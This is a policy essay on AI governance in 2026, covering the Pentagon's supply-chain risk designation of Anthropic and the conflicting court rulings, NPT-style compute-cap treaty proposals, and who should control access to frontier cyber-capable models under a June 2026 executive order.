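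On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept and said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

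The formal designations followed in early March, under two statutes.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
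| Effect on Anthropic | Barred from supplying national security systems | Barred from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, that the company's terms amounted to a veto over operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds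 to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more persuasively that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in the middle of an operation. Commanders do need to know beforehand whether their software will do what they ask.

Anthropic replied that it could not do what the department feared, because it cannot see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has installed it. The department and its contractors test every new version before using it. Anthropic had also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

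### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had dropped its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, which left only its lack of trust in Anthropic. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the company should have had notice and a chance to reply. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for his boycott.

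Lin distinguished the government's contractual power from its sovereign power. The department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, but the government had gone beyond anything a customer does by barring Anthropic from every agency and telling private companies to shun it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation under a broader statute, FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it, and that FASCSA requires no bad motive. RedState reports that he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract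 term, not because of what it said about AI policy.

The courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Lin treated the restrictions as written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. In one of these, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic cannot change an installed copy but could train a restriction into the next version. The department could still test that version and decline to install it.

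Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote FASCSA to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and the majority had left contractors to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking being labeled a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk.

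Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as binding, although the California court has permanently blocked the other designation.

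### A sabotage law in a contract dispute

A supply-chain law can in principle apply to a domestic company, because a foreign agent could infiltrate an American supplier, and an American could sabotage a weapon for reasons of his own. Sabotage is a special danger because the saboteur hides it, so the buyer cannot protect itself by reading the contract. But Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow, and the department could protect itself by buying from another supplier, which Hegseth said it was able to do.

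Katsas's reading also makes the definition so wide that it covers every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer". If that layer can make a model refuse a military request, it too manipulates the model in Katsas's sense. Because the definition does not distinguish between these suppliers, the outcome depends on which one the Secretary objects to. FASCSA does require him to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, but these conditions restrain him only if courts examine his reasons closely.

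In January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. The department could have addressed its worry about subcontractors with a milder rule, requiring contractors to apply the same condition to any AI they used in its work. That rule would have excluded Claude on its existing terms, along with any other model with the same limits, but would have readmitted Anthropic if it dropped them. Lin found no evidence in the record that the department had considered less intrusive measures.

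Urgency is the best excuse for skipping these steps. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it during that time. Anthropic stressed both points in its request for a stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government that believed its supplier might sabotage a battle would not normally wait six months. It would also be unlikely to discuss cooperation on Mythos with that supplier, as the White House did in April.

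### The product and the supplier

A rule targets the supplier rather than the product if it would treat the same product differently when another company offered it on the same terms. The AI Act's main duties would apply to both companies in the same way. If an American firm downloaded DeepSeek's R1 and hosted it in Virginia, a rule about where data goes would allow federal agencies to use it, but the No Adversarial AI Act would still exclude it. That exclusion makes sense to the extent that the danger is in the weights, but not if the danger is that the Chinese government reads officials' prompts.

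A supplier's identity can be relevant when the buyer cannot inspect the product well enough, because the buyer then has to consider who made it and what pressure the maker is under. A supplier's opinions are much weaker evidence. Amodei's essays and interviews about autonomous weapons gave the department no information about Claude's code that its own testers could not find out, and a company planning sabotage would be unwise to draw suspicion by first criticising its target in the newspapers. If a company can lose contracts for criticising the department, other suppliers will also keep quiet about faults that the military needs to know about.

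Another useful test is what the supplier would have to change to get back in. A supplier excluded under the AI Act would have to fix its model or its paperwork, while DeepSeek would have to stop being a Chinese company. Anthropic's position depends on which court is right about the government's motive. If the department excluded it for refusing a term, as the D.C. Circuit held, accepting the term should be enough. But the government told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what it had signed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion.

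## Treaties that divide states into those with advanced AI and those without

Some treaties let states that had a technology by a certain date keep it, while other states promise not to acquire it. Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms, but a state excluded by such a treaty has no similar option, because it cannot go back and acquire the technology before that date.

The ground is possession at the time of the treaty, and it looks arbitrary because being first is not a merit. The first state to build nuclear weapons is also the only one to have used them in war, so an early start is hardly evidence of restraint. A law that exempts AI models already on the market has the same weakness. But a government can order companies to withdraw their old models, and nobody can give such an order to the United States or China. The argument for drawing the line anyway depends on that difference:

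1. The more states have the technology, the greater the danger to everyone.
2. Nobody can make the states that already have it give it up at once.
3. A rule that stops the others reduces the danger more than having no rule.
4. The others can reasonably accept the rule, because it protects them too and gives them something in return.

The argument applies even if newcomers are as responsible as the states that are already armed. If any two armed states might go to war by accident, five such states make 10 possible pairs, six make 15 and thirty make 435. The sixth state adds five pairs however peaceful it is. This is a reason to keep the number small, but not to prefer any particular states. The cutoff date determines which states are allowed the technology only because those states already have it and will not give it up.

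This makes the argument awkward for the holders to use. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may well agree, but the kidnapper cannot justify his demand this way, because he made payment necessary. Similarly, a small state can accept an unequal treaty as the best it can get, but when a great power says nobody can disarm it, that is mostly because it refuses to disarm. The argument can justify the treaty as a compromise, but the holders do not gain a right to stay ahead, and they still have a duty to reduce the inequality when they can.

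### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is the best-known treaty that divides states into those with a technology and those without. Article IX of the treaty, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964.

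The cutoff date was already 18 months past when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. This was sensible, because a future date would have encouraged states close to building a bomb to hurry. Explosions are also fairly public, so there was little room to dispute which states qualified.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and requires parties to help one another do so where they can. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. This commitment is weaker than the promise not to acquire weapons. Inspectors can catch a state that diverts uranium,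 but Article VI sets no deadline or penalty, so a nuclear power can negotiate for decades and keep its weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the treaty has 191 parties and is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea signed and then left. We can't know what would have happened without the treaty, but nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

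### India's complaint and India's exception

India never accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, 4 states opposed it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and France, according to a list that the IAEA printed with the text. In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in an essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), which makes three main complaints.

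He first accuses the nuclear powers of inconsistency, asking why India's weapons would be dangerous if theirs make them safer. One answer is that any sixth nuclear state adds to the danger, because it creates new pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war. Pakistan tested its own weapons 17 days after India's first tests, which is some evidence for this.

Singh's complaint about permanence is harder to answer. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and without conditions, while the five powers were modernising their arsenals. He thought this made the inequality permanent. If the five powers do not disarm, the other states no longer get one of the main things they were promised.

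He also points out that many states without bombs had a nuclear ally to protect them, while India had no such guarantee and lay between China and Pakistan. He calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". The comparison exaggerates in one respect, because the treaty bound only states that joined it and India was free to refuse. But because India refused, the countries that export nuclear fuel and equipment largely stopped selling to it.

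Those exporters coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), its members agreed by consensus to an exception, proposed by the United States, that let them trade with India's civilian nuclear programme under IAEA inspection. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's promises, including to follow the group's export rules and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom objected that the exception broke the rules of the NPT and that the United States had put heavy pressure on six governments that opposed it.

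A state's conduct is a better ground for restricting it than the date it first tested a nuclear weapon, because a state can change its conduct. But the 2008 exception that opened civilian nuclear trade to India names only India and sets no standard that another state could meet. It was also unfair to countries that had joined the NPT and kept to its terms. Brazil joined and got civilian trade but no nuclear weapons, while India stayed out and eventually got both. A state considering an AI treaty could conclude that it would do better to stay out until it is too important to exclude.

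### Why AI is different

A country can have nuclear power stations without nuclear weapons, and inspectors can usually tell when it is moving from power to weapons. That separation made the bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. With AI, the same model that helps a hospital write software may also be able to attack the hospital's network. A state that gives up frontier AI gives up useful products as well as dangerous capabilities, so it needs more in return than a state that gives up only nuclear weapons.

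AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear test explosion. Its capabilities improve gradually, and a dividing line based on training compute becomes less accurate as developers learn to build more capable systems with less compute.

Disarmament is also harder to prove for AI than for nuclear weapons, where inspectors can watch engineers dismantle a warhead. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that the largest open-weight models are only about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. Even a government that had deleted every copy of a model might be unable to convince its rivals, so the claim that holders cannot disarm is more credible for AI than for nuclear weapons.

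Because models are easy to copy, states with advanced AI can also share a model without losing it, whereas a country that gives away a warhead has one fewer. States with advanced AI can therefore reduce the inequality by sharing models that are safe. If a model is too dangerous to share, the states without it have reason to ask why the others may keep running it.

The most important difference is that the NPT lets five states keep the weapon it exists to contain, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let nobody have artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think it would threaten everyone, whoever built it. The draft is more equal than the NPT on this point, but states would still be unequal in what they keep below the limit.

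### Three proposals for limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to adapt the nuclear model, and took principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, while smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, so that nobody could turn an old model into a much stronger one.

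The limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. To enforce the limit, states would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s outside such a facility would need about two years to reach the limit. The treaty's technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

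The United States and China would also have to obey the cap, and they would give up the most, because they have most of the developers that can exceed it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But the two states would also have powers that no other state had. They would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. An Indian laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need permission from two foreign governments, while an American one would need it from China and its own government.

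Barnett builds on this draft and asks what governments should do now to keep such a treaty possible. He would again cap training for all states and let them run existing models, which he assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. In the meantime, he wants chip-making to stay concentrated, with manufacturing equipment going only to places likely to accept inspections later. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing over the internet.

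Barnett describes the costs of his proposals as relatively small. They probably are for the United States, but a country with no chip industry would find it harder to start one and would have fewer chips of its own, years before any treaty gave it something in return. His advice is sound if the aim is to know where the chips are, but the countries with the least would have to make the first sacrifice.

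In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on the computing used to train and run AI. He wants to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, while encouraging powerful tools that stay under human control. Governments would enforce the limits through law and through security features built into chips. They could start with closer domestic oversight and stricter liability, and add international agreements later.

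| Proposal | Who may still train | Who may run existing models | Are the leading states equally bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Anyone up to 10²² FLOP; up to 10²⁴ with American and Chinese approval | Treaty members, on inspected chips; small groups of chips escape inspection | By the cap, yes; but the United States and China approve other states' runs |
| Barnett | Anyone below the cap | Anyone, while the models are not catastrophically dangerous | By the cap, yes; but they would keep most chips and chip-making |
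| Aguirre | Anyone below the cap, with safety guarantees for the most capable systems | Anyone, within a limit on computing | Yes, once the limits are international |

### Equal limits and unequal holdings

A treaty can limit future training equally for every state and still preserve existing inequality. Suppose that before the treaty, country A has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and owns a million advanced chips, while country B has no frontier model and owns 2,000 chips. If the treaty bars both from training any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, A keeps a model trained with 100 times as much compute as B may use for any model.

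Better training methods could close this gap. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, B could match A's old model after a little over four years, and at the faster rate, after about 13 months. But to prevent dangerous models from soon fitting under the cap, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, which would keep B behind.

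The draft would also let the council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, which would preserve A's lead in chips. If both countries' stocks grew by 10%, A would gain 100,000 chips and B 200. B could not easily build its own chip factories, because it would need consent from both the United States and China to buy the equipment. Aguirre's limit on running AI would restrain A more than a limit on training alone would, but if it applied to each system separately, A could still run far more systems than B.

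Open-weight models make the division less severe. A state without advanced AI of its own can download one today, and a treaty is unlikely to reverse that. If a treaty stopped progress now, that state would have roughly what the leading states had half a year earlier, going by AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It would not have the strongest models that companies keep on their own servers. Chinese officials have also discussed keeping more of their country's models closed.

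One response would be to forbid everyone to run a model trained above the cap, which would be equal but could leave everyone worse off. If A uses its model to diagnose diseases, switching it off helps nobody in B, but if the model can break into B's power stations, B has a strong reason to want it off. Scher and colleagues judged the danger of running existing models by those of August 2025. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking. The longer governments wait to agree on a cap, the more dangerous the models that the holders would keep, and the closer the treaty would come to being as unequal as the NPT.

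Negotiations would add to this problem. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips, and developers would have a similar reason to finish one last large training run. The NPT avoided a rush by using a cutoff date that had already passed. An AI treaty could also use a past date, but a state that had trained a model after that date could not prove that it had deleted the model.

Country B might sign anyway, but that would not show that the terms were fair. Under the draft, states that stayed out would normally get no AI chips, and members could also cut off their access to rented computing and hosted models. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military attacks on its data centres. Leaving would also be difficult. The NPT requires three months' notice, while Scher and colleagues would require twelve, during which the departing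 state must surrender or disable its large groups of chips. This would probably be much easier to enforce against B, whose 2,000 chips inspectors could carry away in a few lorries, than against a nuclear power with a million.

Threats to attack states that refuse to sign may be justified if superintelligence could kill everyone, since a single state outside the treaty could then endanger all the others. But signing to avoid an attack does not mean a state accepts the distribution of advanced AI as reasonable, so the states with advanced AI still owe that state a justification for keeping it.

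### What the other states want

States without frontier AI have mostly asked for equal access, and China has asked for it on their behalf. General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024, calls for a fair, open and "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI and for help for developing countries to build their own capacity. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. India made "democratising AI resources" one of the themes of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

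These texts do not require anyone to sell chips, and the United States let the resolution pass while it was restricting exports to China. The wording also leaves the main question open, because a cap that applied to every country would be literally non-discriminatory. A state in B's position should therefore ask about existing models and chips as well as future rules.

### Can sharing the benefits make up for it?

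Holders could compensate the other states with a share of AI's benefits, such as access to models, computing power, medicines or money. The NPT makes an unusually specific promise of this kind. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Article V promised these benefits to states without bombs, at a price that excluded research and development costs, through an international body in which those states were adequately represented. The explosions proved impractical and the promise was never fulfilled, but its terms are a useful model. Under similar terms for AI, B's clinics would pay for the electricity and chips a model uses, but not for the cost of training it.

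The draft by Scher and colleagues is much vaguer. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and the accompanying plan mentions pooled resources that would spare countries the cost of their own programmes. But the draft gives members no right to use models they did not train unless the owner agrees, so B would have a duty not to build advanced AI and no guarantee that it could use any.

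Any promise of access also has to hold when the parties quarrel. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models with a single letter. Small buyers who rented computing, as Barnett suggests, would face the same risk. Chips on B's own territory or published parameters would be safer. For a model too dangerous to publish, the treaty's technical body could run a second copy in a neutral country and serve every member from there. This would give thieves another target, so it makes sense only if the second site is as secure as the first.

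Even reliable access replaces only part of what a state loses. A patient in B mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, wherever the model was trained. B's government would also like its companies to earn money from AI, and would like some control over what the model refuses to do and how well it handles local languages. Money can make up for lost earnings, and some further training of a shared model, which the draft allows, could help with languages, but neither gives B the bargaining power of a country that can build its own model.

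How much compensation B deserves depends on whether the leading states stop too. If nobody may train a stronger model, B loses the chance to catch up, but the gap stops growing, and a permanent right to use the best existing models would repair much of the damage. If the United States and China kept training while B was forbidden to, each new model would widen the gap, and access to last year's models would be poor compensation. The American states that banned DeepSeek's app from government devices did not consider a good Chinese model a substitute for having American ones. Brazil and India have the same reason to doubt an offer that lets them use advanced models but not build them.

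## Who may decide, and by what procedure

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese officials approve other countries' training runs. India could accept the limit on training and still object to letting those two governments apply it, because having a good reason for a restriction does not give anyone the authority to impose it. A woman who sees her neighbour driving drunk has good reason to want him off the road, but she may not confiscate his licence, though a court can do so after hearing him.

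A good reason for a restriction does not give an official the authority to impose it. When Hegseth told military suppliers to have nothing to do with Anthropic, he had no legal power to do so, and proof that the company was dangerous would not have given him that power. An office with full legal authority, open hearings and an appeal board could still refuse people because of where they were born, and its fair procedure would not make that ground legitimate. Fair procedure can reduce the mistakes officials make in applying a good ground, and make it harder for them to use that ground as a pretext.

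### What a procedure adds

Suppose a water company in Ohio applies for access to a restricted model that finds software flaws, and the office in charge refuses. If the office had published its criteria, the company would have known it needed, say, a physical security key for every account, and could have bought the keys before applying. Outsiders could also have noticed if the office approved a company without keys. If the office gives reasons for its refusal, the company may discover that the office mistook it for a firm with a similar name. An appeal sends the case to someone who did not make the first decision and has no need to defend it.

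Notice matters most to an organisation that already has the model, because it gives the organisation time to answer an accusation or finish a repair before losing access. Periodic review lets the office identify changes that would make a refusal pointless, such as a new open-weight model with the same skills. With review alone, a restriction stays in place if a busy office does nothing. An expiry date prevents this by ending the restriction unless the office argues for it again.

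These safeguards can also give criminals access. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, a check wrongly refused 495 honest people and let in 10 of the 100 criminals. Suppose everyone it refused appeals, and the appeal board admits 60% of the honest people and 10% of the criminals. That lets in 297 more honest people and 9 more criminals, raising the number of criminals with access from 10 to 19. The appeal board should therefore demand stronger proof where someone could do irreparable damage in a single session.

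Some secrecy is justified, because attackers would rephrase their requests if a developer published exactly which ones set off its classifiers. But an attacker learns very little from an eligibility rule, such as one that water companies qualify if they use security keys. Urgency can justify acting before hearing the other side, for instance when somebody seems to have stolen an account, as long as the hearing follows within days.

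### When companies choose

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they can hold one back the same day their testers find something alarming. But when they decide who gets access, they are choosing among their own customers, investors and rivals. Google, for example, is a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and also competes with Anthropic. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Anthropic's investors. Google's software is so widely used that it probably belonged among the partners anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how much the investment and the rivalry affected the choice.

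Four employees of the telecommunications company Comcast, in a proposal published by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, describe the problems with letting developers choose privately who gets early access. No developer knows all the equipment that power companies, banks and telephone networks use, so a developer may overlook a whole industry. Organisations that are left out cannot tell whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships". If a developer admits one company in an industry but not another, customers may move to the company with access. Comcast would be a strong candidate for early access, but the problems exist regardless of its interest.

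A more fundamental objection is that no private company has the legitimacy to make some of these choices:

1. Security alone does not settle who should get a dangerous model first, so whoever chooses has to apply political criteria as well.
2. People disagree about those criteria, and the choice affects them whether or not they agree with it.
3. They have not authorised the company to choose, and they cannot vote it out.
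4. Only a body that answers to them should make such choices on their behalf.

The cybersecurity agency of a country whose president has just postponed an election might ask a developer for its model. The agency could use it to protect power stations or to break into the opposition's phones. To decide, the developer would have to judge whether the country is still a democracy, a question political scientists dispute even with years of hindsight. A simpler rule, such as giving the model to defenders first, still requires the developer to judge who counts as a defender. An American developer may think first of the companies that American consumers rely on, while a Kenyan may think first of her own government's security team.

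The first three premises are convincing in cases like these, but less so for a technical question such as how many computers run a certain program. The fourth is too strong. A company that has just built a dangerous model has to decide what to do with it, even if it decides to give it to everyone or to no one. It seems reasonable to let the company decide until someone with a better claim is ready to. A national government has a better claim, but only over some of the people affected. Americans can vote out a president who leaves their hospitals exposed, but customers of an Indian bank who are also affected have no vote in that election.

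In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a company's decisions start to resemble government when its contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected cannot easily negotiate. He calls this private governance. The risk to people's rights is greatest when the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. A hospital that wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 faced most of these conditions. It had no equally good alternative and no right of review, though Anthropic had explained its general criteria. The hospital would become less dependent on Anthropic once other developers released similar models. By Marciniak's criteria, the risk is therefore greatest in the first months after a release,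 when the developer's choice of recipients also matters most.

### Treating developers like electricity companies

Vipra and Korinek's remedy would let a company keep its model but limit its freedom to choose customers. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so a large supplier can undercut a small one. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company or a few can serve everyone most cheaply. If these models become an input to most of the economy, anyone who cannot get them will be at a great disadvantage, and the government has a case for requiring suppliers to offer access without discrimination.

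Their example is American public utility law, which requires electricity companies to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. The Federal Power Act forbids utilities from giving anyone an undue preference or making unreasonable differences in rates, service or facilities. For AI, a similar duty would also stop a developer from favouring its own products over those that other companies build on its model.

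Such a duty would help the small security firm that met the same requirements as CrowdStrike but did not get Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have to admit it on the same terms or show a regulator how the two firms differed. The word "undue" allows refusals on safety grounds, though the developer would have to be able to explain each refusal. An electricity company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring, and a developer could likewise refuse a customer that used the same password for every account.

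The comparison with utilities has two weaknesses. First, a developer, unlike an electricity company, has to ask what customers will do with its product. The regulator would often have to second-guess judgements about purpose and trust, which is much harder than comparing bills. Second, the evidence for natural monopoly is mixed. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had models that could complete long simulated attacks, and open-weight models were some months behind. Utility-style duties therefore seem better suited to the short period when only one developer has a particular kind of model than to permanent regulation of the whole industry. Vipra and Korinek themselves propose these duties for the most advanced models and expect stiff competition among the rest.

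### The executive order of June 2026

The US government began to take part in the choice in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are covered.

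Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and work with the government to select those partners to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These kinds of organisation waited longest for Mythos, so in this respect the order's stated aims are fairer than the companies' first choices.

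By its terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models or create any right enforceable against the government. A developer may therefore decline to take part, but a rural hospital that never hears from the trusted-partner scheme cannot sue to enforce the order's promise to help it.

Ten days after the order, the June directive on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the directive showed the government can also require what companies offer voluntarily. Any developer invited to cooperate after that had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

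### GPT-5.6 and the July reports

OpenAI received such an invitation within two weeks, before the framework meant to govern such cases existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

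OpenAI agreed to the request. According to Quartz (2026), it came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and about 20 partners were to get access first. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike the order Anthropic had received.

OpenAI has described the government's role in two different ways. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a memo to employees, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The government has much more power if it can reject partners than if it is only told who they are. If Altman's version is accurate, about 20 organisations got the model because officials approved each of them, on criteria that neither OpenAI nor the government published.

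OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners who need them. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling its model to more people, but it had also given a partial account of the danger. Under OpenAI's own published standard, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series, was not Critical for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete attack on its own.

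In July the government's role seemed to grow. A CNBC report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the latest models. The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for and repair software flaws. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving who receives the models, but the June order directs it only to coordinate scanning and repairs.

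A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases, saying that meetings and tests were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial and the report may both be partly true. The government could leave a developer free to release its model to everyone, but insist on a say in who gets any earlier, limited access. Under the order, officials are expected to help select partners. But "scope" would ordinarily include who gets the model, so if the anonymous sources are right that approval is compulsory, the denial is misleading at best.

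CNBC thought Project Glasswing and Daybreak might not continue, but both did. Anthropic was still adding organisations in August, in collaboration with the government, and OpenAI was still publishing its own access tiers in November. This is evidence that the government had not completely taken over the choice of who gets access, though it could still have been vetoing the companies' choices without the public knowing.

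### What changed when the choice moved

The framework was ready at the start of August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public could not find out which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be.

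According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day government review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

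The framework leaves out open models, and it is hard to explain this by their risk. Nobody can withdraw published parameters, so an open model needs review before release even more than a closed one. The administration may have wanted to protect open development, which is a respectable aim, or it may have thought that Chinese developers would ignore the framework anyway. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

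| | Glasswing and Daybreak | The White House process, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold for models | Both developers publish capability levels | Classified |
| Criteria for recipients | Published in outline | A general aim, stated in the order |
| Names of recipients | Some, including Glasswing's launch partners | Not published |
| Appeal for those refused | No general right | No enforceable right under the order |
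| Who can remove the decision-makers | Directors and shareholders | Voters, and in some cases Congress |

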